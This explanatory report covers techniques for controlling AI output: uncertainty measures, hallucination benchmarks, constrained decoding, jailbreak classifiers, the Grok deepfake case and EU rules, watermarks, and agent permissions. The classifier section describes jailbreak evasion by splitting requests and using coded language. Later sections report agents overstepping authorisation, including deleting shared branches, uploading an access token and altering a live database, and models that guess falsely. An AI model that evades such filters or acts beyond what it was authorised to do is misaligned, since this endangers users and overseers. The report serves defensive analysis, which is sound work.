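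*An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds* (2025) later applied the method to a language model that solved spatial puzzles by writing small logic programs. The method beat ordinary sampling, but calibrating it on a varied mix of puzzles did not improve its results on puzzles that needed much longer reasoning. This is a common problem when new data differ from the calibration data.

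### Deleting doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove claims from a single answer until the rest are probably all true. A language model first splits the answer into separate claims, and each claim gets a confidence score. One way to score a claim is to have the model answer several more times and count how many of the new answers support it.

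Take an invented summary of a benefits claim, which a person has checked against the file:

| Claim in the summary | Confidence | True? |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant stopped work on 3 March | 0.95 | yes |
| Her doctor recommends six weeks' rest | 0.90 | yes |
| Her employer paid sick pay in April | 0.70 | no |
| She has no savings | 0.60 | yes |

This summary's calibration score is 0.70, the highest confidence of any false claim in it, because deleting every claim with a confidence of 0.70 or less would leave only true ones. A summary with no false claims scores 0. The office scores 999 summaries this way and again takes the 900th smallest score, say 0.80. Software then deletes every claim with a confidence of 0.80 or less from each new summary. By the same argument as for the queues, all the remaining claims will be true in at least 90% of new summaries.

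Mohri and Hashimoto tested the idea on biographies, short factual questions and maths problems, with GPT-4 as the main model. They could guarantee an 80% to 90% probability that the output was fully correct while keeping most of the original text. This was an advance in 2024 because it gave a whole paragraph a testable error rate.

However, the guarantee covers only false claims left in the text, not true ones that were removed. Software can always meet the target by deleting more, since a blank page contains no false claims. In the example, a cut-off of 0.80 also removes the true claim that the woman has no savings, which might decide her case. Deletion can also make the remaining text misleading. If "she can return to work" stays and "only with a reduced workload" goes, the text omits the condition her doctor set.

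A person or a model also has to judge which claims are true. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), a second model can do this by scoring how well a reference text supports each claim and applying a cut-off to the score. This is much cheaper than paying people to check thousands of claims, but the 90% then describes agreement with the second model's judgements, including the mistaken ones.

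### Improvements in 2025 and 2026

In reasoning, claims depend on each other. If software deletes step 2 of a calculation and keeps step 3, each remaining line may be true, but the reader cannot follow how one leads to the next. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be true and supported by what comes before. It maps which claims depend on which, and uses that map to decide which to keep. On maths problems, it reached 90% factuality under this stricter definition while keeping at least 80% of the claims.

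When every prompt has the same cut-off, a good average can hide a bad result for one group, as with the languages described above. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) lets the cut-off vary with features of the input. This made results more reliable within subgroups and often gave a better trade-off between the size of the sets and how often they contained a correct answer. The improvement applies only to groups that the chosen features can distinguish, so it still gives no guarantee for any particular claimant.

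*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) changes when the check happens. It treats an answer as a series of steps, where s₁ is the probability that the first step is right and each later s is the probability that a step is right given everything before it. The chance that the whole answer is right is the product:

P(all K steps are right) = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K

Ten sentences with a probability of 0.99 each have a combined probability of 0.90, which just meets a 90% target, while ten at 0.98 have a combined probability of only 0.82. The method samples from answers that meet the target, which keeps more useful text than cutting claims out of a finished answer. Its guarantee is also more useful for decisions because it applies to the answers that pass the check rather than to an average over all answers. However, the proof uses the true probability of each step, which a working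 system has to estimate.

*IntroConformal* (2026) measures uncertainty in models that write about pictures, using confidence scores from the model itself. It needs no extra training or outside checker, so an insurer could run it cheaply on photographs of dented cars. It would be a poor safeguard against a model that consistently mistakes shadows for dents, because nothing outside the model is involved in the check.

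### Measuring how much the answers disagree

A simpler approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measurement. Their software samples several answers and groups them by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. It then computes how evenly the answers spread over the groups:

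semantic entropy = −Σ p_k × log₂ p_k

Here p_k is the share of answers in group k. Suppose an officer asks the model for a claimant's appeal deadline, and of its ten answers, seven mean 14 May, two mean 30 May and one means 14 June. The entropy is −(0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1), or about 1.16 bits. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0 bits, however they were worded, and ten different dates would give about 3.32. Without the grouping step, ten phrasings of "14 May" could look as uncertain as ten different dates.

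Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine and arithmetic. In randomly chosen pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong answer had the higher semantic entropy about 79% of the time. The figure was 69% for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning, and chance would give 50%. The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are far weaker than current ones, so the size of the advantage may have changed.

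A result of 79% is good enough to decide which answers staff should check first, but too low to let the other answers through unchecked when a mistake would be serious. The entropy is also not a probability, so before using it with the cost formula for thresholds, an organisation would have to check a few hundred answers and work out how often answers at each entropy level were wrong.

The measure detects answers that the model makes up afresh each time but, as its inventors acknowledge, misses false information that the model has learned and repeats. Suppose the law changed the appeal period from 30 days to 60 after the model's training ended. All ten sampled answers might be 30 days, giving an entropy of 0. Such errors are the most damaging in an automated system because every claimant gets the same mistake, as with Robodebt's averaging. The measure can also raise false alarms. A question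 such as "What can I use as proof of address?" has several correct answers, so a model that gives a different one each time looks uncertain.

### Asking the model how sure it is

Software can also prompt the model to give a confidence level with its answer. This adds almost no computation, but the results have been disappointing. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that models mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and were right less often than those figures implied.

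The later stages of training seem to cause part of the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the expected calibration error of the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to the options in a multiple-choice exam. The error was 0.007, which is close to perfect, before the training that made the model a helpful assistant, and 0.074 afterwards.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models hallucinate for two reasons. First, some facts, such as strangers' birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they argue, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Second, later training doesn't stop the guessing because developers compete on test scores, and most tests give one point for a right answer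 and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits when it doesn't know.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that test instructions state a confidence level t, and that a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. This is the same reasoning as Chow's rule for classifiers, except that the people testing the system set the threshold instead of the organisation using it.

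In a test of two OpenAI models from 2025 on short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. Ranking the models by correct answers alone puts o4-mini ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many false answers.

Test designers have only partly accounted for uncertainty. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the prompt for HLE-Diamond, a hard exam for language models, requires a confidence score with every answer, but the mark depends only on whether the answer is right. The firm, which compares AI models, does reward restraint in its overall index, 5% of which depends on how rarely a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one.

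### How often current models guess

That part of the index comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall in business, law, health, science, software engineering and the humanities. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions, and only three models managed more right answers than wrong ones. The version from October 2026 has 3,000 questions. Another language model grades each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

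incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The rate excludes questions that the model answered correctly. It also depends on how much effort the model puts into reasoning before it answers, which users can set in most models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives the rates for Claude Opus 5.5 and the two Gemini models at high effort.

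| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high, its top setting | 4% |

When GPT-6.2 Astra did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 60% of the time, compared with 4% for Argon. Differences this large suggest that guessing depends heavily on what developers train for, which supports Kalai and colleagues' second argument. Carbon's own figures differ almost threefold between two settings of one model, so a rate is hard to interpret unless the setting is reported with it.

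The hallucination rate measures wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not get right, not of all its answers, so a model that gives few wrong answers can still have a high rate. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best accuracy on the test, 79% at maximum effort, and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrong. Dividing that by the 21% it did not get right gives a hallucination rate of roughly 57%, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's.

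A model can also have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had one of the lowest rates, 8%, and a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. Anyone choosing a model should look at accuracy and the hallucination rate together. A model that declines to answer when unsure can still be accurate. Carbon had the best result on this test in late October when Artificial Analysis combined the two measures.

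Companies may define the hallucination rate differently in their own figures. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI first published a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and then changed it to 2%. That month, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51% for the same model at maximum effort. The 2% and the 51% can both be accurate, so a buyer needs to see the numerator and denominator of each. The 51% also comes from the older set of questions, so it does not show that OpenAI's models got worse by November. GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 92% on that older set, so GPT-6 Astra was a large improvement.

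None of these figures predicts how often a benefits office's assistant would mislead a claimant, because the test covers general knowledge and the assistant would be given the office's rules. The office could run a small version of the test by asking 200 questions that the rules do not answer and counting how often the assistant answers anyway.

### Which decisions these measures can support

Conformal prediction can support automatic decisions when there are few possible outputs and mistakes are easy to correct. Routing a shop's messages is a good example, provided the shop knows the error rate among messages that software routes without human review. The same method works for a generator that can only choose from a list.

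When a model gives a short factual answer, such as an accident date read from a claim file, disagreement between samples is a workable reason to send the case to a person. An officer can use claim filtering for a first draft if they also have the file and check it for what the software left out. Both methods save staff time, and a person or a record remains available to catch what they miss.

These methods are not reliable enough for letters that refuse someone a benefit. An office that sends 10,000 such letters a month and meets a 90% target can still expect up to 1,000 of them to contain something false. It could choose a stricter target, but with n calibration letters the smallest error allowance is 1 / (n + 1), so an allowance of 0.1% requires 999 letters in which someone has checked every claim. The cut-off would then be the highest score among the 999, and one false claim with a high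 confidence score could raise it so far that software would delete nearly everything from every new letter.

A letter that contains only true statements can still apply the wrong rule or omit the claimant's best evidence. No measure of the model's uncertainty will reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. To catch an outdated appeal deadline, for example, the office has to compare the letter with the current law.

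## Restricting and filtering generated text, images and audio

An organisation can control what a generated letter contains even if it cannot tell how likely the letter is to be true. It can restrict the model to certain outputs in advance, or use a filter to block bad outputs afterwards. Restriction suits tasks where the organisation can list everything it would accept, while filtering suits those where it can only describe what it would never accept.

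### Fixed answers and templates

A template allows a model to produce more varied text than a fixed list of answers does. Suppose a benefits office builds its letters from five parts and approves four versions of each. The model picks the versions, and ordinary software inserts the name, the amount and the deadline from the office's records. This allows 4^5 = 1,024 different letters, but staff have to approve only 20 passages and look for any that contradict each other. The model cannot invent a deadline, because it never writes one. It can still pick the wrong passage, and a claimant with unusual circumstances may get a letter that doesn't quite fit their case.

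*Constrained decoding* enforces a format while the model writes. Before picking each token, software sets the probability of any token that would break the format to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1:

new probability = old probability / total old probability of all permitted tokens

Take a form whose "decision" field accepts only "approve", "refer" or "refuse", and assume that each word is a single token:

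| Next token | Model's probability | Permitted? | Probability after the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.40 | no | 0 |
| approve | 0.24 | yes | 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.60 |
| refer | 0.12 | yes | 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.30 |
| refuse | 0.04 | yes | 0.04 / 0.40 = 0.10 |
| all other tokens | 0.20 | no | 0 |

If the software picks the most likely token, the field reads "approve". When a permitted value takes several tokens, the software repeats the step for each token, allowing only those that can still lead to a permitted value. The same method works for dates, amounts and whole data records. OpenAI reported in 2024 that, in its tests, one of its models followed complicated formats 93% of the time with training alone, and that adding constrained decoding raised this to 100%.

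A form in the right format can still contain the wrong decision. In the example, the most likely token was "The", perhaps because the model would have written "The payslip is missing". The constraint blocked that sentence, and the model produced an approval instead. Including a value such as "refer" helps only if the model selects it. The software can also record the total probability of the permitted tokens before rescaling, which is 0.40 here. If that total is very low, the model would probably have given some other kind of answer without the constraint, so a person should look at the case.

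Evidence is mixed on whether constraints make answers less accurate. Zhi Rui Tam and colleagues found in 2024 that strict formats made several models worse at reasoning but helped on some classification tasks. One cause was the order of the fields. On one puzzle, GPT-3.5 Turbo always filled in the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not inform the answer. In 2025, Saibo Geng and colleagues found that constrained decoding slightly improved accuracy on similar tasks.

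Debangshu Banerjee and colleagues (2025) let models reason in free text and constrained only the parts that needed a strict format, which raised accuracy on symbolic reasoning problems by up to 10 percentage points. Most of the harm from format constraints therefore seems to come from making a model answer too early, and an organisation can avoid it by letting the model reason before it fills the constrained field. Zhang and Qi's best model also reasoned before it chose from its fixed list.

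### A two-stage filter in detail

An *input filter* checks a user's request before the model answers, and an *output filter* checks the answer. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. Filters provide a second barrier because some users find prompts, known as *jailbreaks*, that defeat this training.

Anthropic's first system of this kind, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from written rules about what the model may and may not help with. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, these filters cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but required 23.7% more computation and refused 0.38% of harmless queries.

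Each of the two filters judged only its half of the conversation, so an attacker could evade them by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces, or by getting the model to answer in coded language that meant little without the question. Such disguises also make the model less capable. A Claude model's score on a hard science exam fell from 74% to 49% under one disguise and to 32% under another. This wide range suggests that attackers might find a disguise that weakens the model less.

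Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a replacement that works in two stages:

1. As the model processes each token, its network produces internal numbers called activations. A *probe* turns them into a probability of harm with the same kind of formula as the logistic regression for card fraud, 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b)), where a is the list of activations and training sets w and b.
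2. Software averages the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word does not stop an answer.
3. If the average passes a threshold, a separate language model reads the request and the answer so far, and gives its own score.
4. The system combines the two scores as log-odds, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the second model. If the result is too high, it stops the answer.

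The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. A probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate model with only 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The first stage can have many false alarms, since a false alarm only sends the conversation to the second stage. Combining the two scores also caught more attacks than either score alone, because the probe and the second model tend to make different mistakes.

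Cunningham and colleagues ran the system alongside a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of it, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, out of a million exchanges, the probe would send 55,000 to the second stage and the system would refuse 500. If ten of the million were real attempts to get help with a weapon and the system caught them all, the other 490 refusals would still go to harmless users, which is the base-rate effect again. Even so, refusing about one harmless exchange in 2,000 is worth accepting to block such help.

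Paid testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A *high-risk vulnerability* was an attack that produced answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as complete as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Share of traffic refused | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities |
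|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| One filter for the whole conversation | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a *universal jailbreak*, meaning here one attack that worked on all eight questions. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

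The reduction in computing is the best supported of these results. The new architecture accounts for only a small part of the drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the 2025 system, and when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt that design with newer components, its refusal rate was 0.073%. The two intermediate systems refused even less than the final one.

The evidence on security is weaker. At the old design's rate of 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, testers would find an average of 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The tests also used different models and rewards. Testers in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Someone might be able to do the same to the final version.

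### Filters that anyone can download

Organisations without their own research team can use filters that AI companies publish. Meta, Google and OpenAI each released one in 2025, and each company's own tests give some idea of its accuracy:

| Filter | What it checks | What it looks for | Result in the company's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Guard 4 | text and images, in requests and answers | 14 set categories of harm | missed 31% of harmful English text and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless text |
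| Google's ShieldGemma 2 | images | sexual, dangerous and violent content | missed 8% to 10% of harmful images, depending on the category |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | text | whatever a written policy forbids | got every label right in 46% of cases when it had to apply several policies at once |

These numbers are not comparable across filters, because each company used its own test set and OpenAI's measure is especially strict. Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma 2 are relatively small and come with set categories, so they suit a service that wants to block common kinds of harmful content cheaply. OpenAI's filter takes the customer's own policy as input and reasons about it before giving a verdict. A shop could forbid its chatbot to promise refunds and change the rule the next day without retraining anything. This reasoning takes more time and computing power, and OpenAI acknowledges that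 a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better.

An organisation that downloads a filter should test it on its own traffic before relying on any published figure. It also has to decide what happens when the filter flags something. It makes sense to block an answer about suicide methods, for example, but the user may need a crisis line number more than an error message.

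### Why a wrong decision can pass every filter

A filter that reads only the generated text can detect instructions for making a nerve agent, because they are dangerous whoever receives them, but whether a decision is wrong can depend on facts outside the text. Suppose two claimants get the same letter: "We have refused your claim because your savings are above the limit." One has £40,000 in the bank. The other has £400, and the system confused her account with that of someone with the same name. The filter can't distinguish the correct refusal from the wrong one, because its input is the same in both cases.

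Software or a person has to compare the second letter with the bank record to catch the error. Unfairness can be even harder to find. If an office refuses 30% of claims from one group and 15% from another with equally strong cases, each letter may look reasonable, and someone would have to compare many decisions to see the difference.

A filter also needs examples of what to block. For weapons, experts can write rules and produce thousands of forbidden and permitted conversations, as Anthropic did. This method doesn't work for wrong benefit decisions, because the right decision depends on facts outside the text. Adding a content filter to a benefits system is worthwhile because it will block insults, threats and leaked passwords, but it hardly reduces the risk of wrongly refusing someone benefits.

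### Images, audio and video

A system that makes or edits pictures can check for misuse at three points, one of which is the prompt. Checking the prompt takes the least computation because it can stop a request before the system generates an image. But the same words can be harmless or abusive depending on the picture. For example, "Change her into swimwear" might refer to a shop's paid model or to a classmate.

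Software can compare an uploaded image's digital fingerprint with a database of known child abuse images, which catches copies but not new pictures. A classifier can estimate whether a photo shows a real person or a child. It cannot determine whether the person agreed to the edit, so a cautious service would refuse requests to undress anyone in an uploaded photo unless it had proof of consent.

A check on the finished image covers what the model produced, including content that the prompt gave no hint of. It is the most expensive of the three checks because the service has already paid to generate the image. The checks complement each other, and a service that allows photo editing needs all of them.

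Some text and images are harmful only in combination. A photo of a front door is harmless, and so is "She gets home at six and lives alone", but together they could help a stalker. Separate text and image filters would pass both. Shruti Palaskar and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on 8,187 pairs of images and text. The models were right more than 90% of the time when one part was clearly harmful by itself, but only 20% to 55% of the time when they had to consider the two together. In about a third of the errors on these combined cases, the model had judged the image and the text correctly when it saw each separately.

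Error rates for images can be high even without this complication. In Meta's single-image tests, Llama Guard 4 missed 59% of harmful cases and wrongly flagged 9% of harmless ones. If 1% of 10,000 uploads were harmful, a filter with those rates would catch 41 of the 100 harmful uploads and flag 891 harmless ones, so fewer than 5% of its flags would be correct. ShieldGemma 2 did much better on Google's test, but between 4% and 20% of its flags were wrong, and that share would rise on a service where harmful images are rarer than in the test.

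Checking a video takes much more computation than checking a single image. A ten-minute video at 30 frames a second has 18,000 frames. If checking one frame takes 0.05 seconds, checking them all takes 15 minutes, which is longer than the video. Checking one frame a second cuts that to 30 seconds, but misses half of the images that appear for only half a second. Frame-by-frame checks also miss harm that depends on movement or on the soundtrack.

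Live speech is difficult to filter without delaying it. People speak about 150 words a minute, so a filter that waits for ten words of context holds back the sound for four seconds, which disrupts conversation. If it doesn't wait, listeners hear harmful words before it can block them. Many services turn speech into text first because text filters are cheaper and better tested. However, the transcript loses the tone that can show whether "Nice house you have there" is a compliment or a threat.

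### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025 the social network X introduced a feature that let users alter photos with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Many users asked it to undress people in photos without their consent. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that this produced millions of sexualised images, mostly of women and girls. According to Computer Weekly, the research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok in the week from 25 December. The group found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of images, and 81% of those people presented as women.

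Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that at least 23,000 of the images were child sexual abuse material. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated this number from a sample, counting sexualised images that appeared to show children. The true number is therefore uncertain, but the abuse was undoubtedly widespread.

X's early restrictions on Grok mostly changed who could use its image tools. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* reports that X limited the Grok account's image tools to paid subscribers and blocked users from making intimate images of people in countries where such images are illegal. Requiring payment makes users easier to identify, which may deter some of them, but it does not check the images. Blocking by country also does little to protect a victim if someone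 abroad can still alter their photo. By 15 January 2026, X said it had taken measures to stop the account from creating intimate images of people.

Those measures did not end the problem. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Reuters found that Grok also still generated sexualised images even when users wrote that the person had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). This is damning because a filter usually has to guess about consent, and these prompts stated that there was none.

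Governments reacted quickly, but final decisions have been slow. A photograph in Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* shows that Malaysia was restricting access to Grok by 12 January. The British communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation into X the same day. By October, Ofcom had started to decide whether X broke its duties to protect people from illegal content. The EU's investigation was also unfinished in early December. In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, claiming that the company deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users. No court has ruled on that claim.

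The EU's Digital Services Act already required X to assess and reduce the risks of its service. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. She mainly argues that Europe had a rule that could have prevented much of this and should enforce it before writing more. Grok's absence from the reports supports her argument, though a duty to assess risks is easier to evade than a direct ban.

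### The EU's ban and its exception for safeguards

The EU added such a ban to its AI Act in July 2026, and it took effect on 2 December. It covers AI systems that generate or manipulate either of two kinds of material:

- realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent
- child sexual abuse material

The European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* traces the ban to the negotiating position that EU governments adopted in March 2026, soon after the Grok episode, and to a similar clause from the European Parliament. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

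A company may not sell or launch a system whose purpose is to make such material. The European Union's amendment also bans a general image generator if users could foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes, and if it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent this and correct misuse. A general image generator with such safeguards therefore remains legal even if someone occasionally gets past them.

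The amendment's preamble lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abusive accounts. They count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The test sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". If users made three million abusive requests, a filter that missed 1% would still let through 30,000 images. A regulator should therefore consider how many images get through and how fast the company reacts, as well as the filter's error rate.

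An organisation breaks the ban as a user only if it uses a system in order to make such material. The Act's duties for users do not apply to people acting privately, though criminal law still does. The ban on intimate material also does not cover cartoons, medical images that patients have agreed to, or edits that do not reveal more of a person's body.

Enforcement has started slowly. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU on 3 December, one day after the deadline. That is too early to tell much about whether the ban will work. Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026) reports that the European Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their platforms. This is a sensible place to start because app stores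 are easier to reach than anonymous website owners.

The Commission itself enforces the AI Act for AI built into a very large platform, such as Grok in X. Under the amendment, examination of the AI system starts from the platform's own risk assessment. This is a weak arrangement if a platform can leave its chatbot out of the assessment, as X did, so the Commission needs to specify what the assessments must cover.

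Neither the ban nor a company's filters can fully control models that anyone can download. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in *International AI Safety Report* that modified versions of downloadable image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child abuse material. A person who runs a model on their own computer can leave out the filter. Developers have tried to make models "unlearn" harmful abilities, but others have restored those abilities with fewer than 100 training examples. The effect of removing harmful material before training appears to last longer.

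### Duties to mark generated media

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark the text, images, audio and video their systems produce so that software can detect it as artificial. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply for systems put on the market before then. It does not apply to tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user put in.

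Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must also tell people that the content is artificial. This duty received no extension, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. The exception for reasonable safeguards applies only to the ban on intimate and abusive material, so a company with excellent filters still has to mark its output.

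A *watermark* hides the mark in the content itself. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a well-known method for text in 2023. Before each token, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", and the generator gives green tokens a small boost. A reader notices nothing, but software with the key can count the green tokens. In ordinary text about half should be green, so the test is

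z = (green tokens − T/2) / (√T / 2)

where T is the number of tokens and z measures how far the count is from what chance would produce. With 140 green tokens out of 200, z is about 5.7, and unmarked text would reach that less than once in ten million tries. With 14 out of 20, the same proportion, it would happen about 6% of the time. Watermarks therefore work poorly on short texts. They also work poorly on standard letters, where the model has little choice of words and the boost changes few of them.

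*Provenance data* is a signed record, attached to a file, of what made the file and how it was edited. If a single pixel changes without a new entry, the signature no longer matches. The record can help a newspaper show that a photo came from a particular camera, but it is easy to lose, since a screenshot of the photo doesn't include it.

Both methods are better at confirming that content is artificial than at ruling this out. Bengio and colleagues warn that people can remove, forge or degrade these signals with fairly simple processing. Suppose an insurer receives a photo of a dented car. A valid watermark from an image generator is a good reason to question the claim, although an honest customer may have used an AI tool only to brighten the picture. A missing watermark is almost no evidence that the photo is real, because a fraudster can choose a generator that doesn't add one.

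A mark also does not show whether content is accurate, fair or lawful. A refusal letter with a perfect watermark can still cite the wrong rule, and labelling a sexual deepfake as artificial does not undo the harm to the woman it shows.

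## Permission checks for AI agents

A service can hold back a generated letter until a filter or a person has checked it. An agent's output is often a command or a payment, so the filter or person has to check it before it is carried out.

### What changes when outputs are actions

An agent's actions take effect immediately. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* tells users of the company's agent that pressing the stop button may be too late to prevent an action, and that they should treat an action that has reached an outside system as done.

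An agent's steps also depend on earlier ones. If an agent mistakes a live database for a test copy at its third step, every later command can be sensible in itself and still do damage. Small error rates also add up over many steps. If each of 20 independent steps has a 1% chance of error, about 18% of tasks will contain a mistake.

Whether an action does harm depends as much on what the user authorised as on the action itself. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own computer. The same command would have been fine if the user had asked for it, so a filter that checks only the command cannot distinguish the two cases.

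Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents involving AI agents. In one, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and in another, an agent tried to restructure a live database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeager agents that took initiative the user had not intended. An agent can also misjudge what an action will affect, follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page (*prompt injection*), or pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic said it did not see this last problem in practice at the time. Blocking the action works against all four causes.

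### Limits that need no judgement

The most dependable protection is to make the harmful action impossible. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that a weak model can be given broad credentials and a strong model can be given none. Deployers therefore have to set an agent's permissions separately from choosing its model.

The first safeguard is to limit the credentials an agent uses. Microsoft's workplace agent, Copilot Cowork, inherits its user's permissions, so it cannot open files that the user cannot, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions*. This keeps it away from a colleague's salary records, but most employees have more permissions than any one task requires, often far more. Microsoft also prevents Cowork from deleting files or folders in its OneDrive and SharePoint storage services. Similarly, a benefits office could let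 an agent that answers questions about claims read the records but not change a payment.

A *sandbox* is an isolated environment in which the agent can work freely. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally runs in one that limits it to the current project folder, with no network access unless the user turns it on (OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*). The operating system enforces the file limits, whereas Jason Lemkin's instruction to the Replit agent depended on the model obeying it. In a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and the other 720 needed approval (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, 2026).

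Spending and rate limits cap the loss from unforeseen faults. If a shop's agent can refund at most €100 at a time and €2,000 a day, a fault that goes unnoticed over a three-day weekend costs at most €6,000. The shop can choose this maximum loss without knowing how the model works.

Software can make some actions reversible by keeping deleted records for 30 days, or by running a command as a transaction that it can cancel as a whole. The test system in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) uses transactions. When a check blocks a command, the system undoes the command and tells the agent why it was blocked. Backups help only if the agent cannot delete them too, and none of these methods can recall a sent e-mail.

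Allow and deny lists handle the clear-cut cases. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving company, forbid commands that delete a folder and its contents. Allow lists easily become too broad. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed every command that began with "python". Because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere, this rule allows almost any action.

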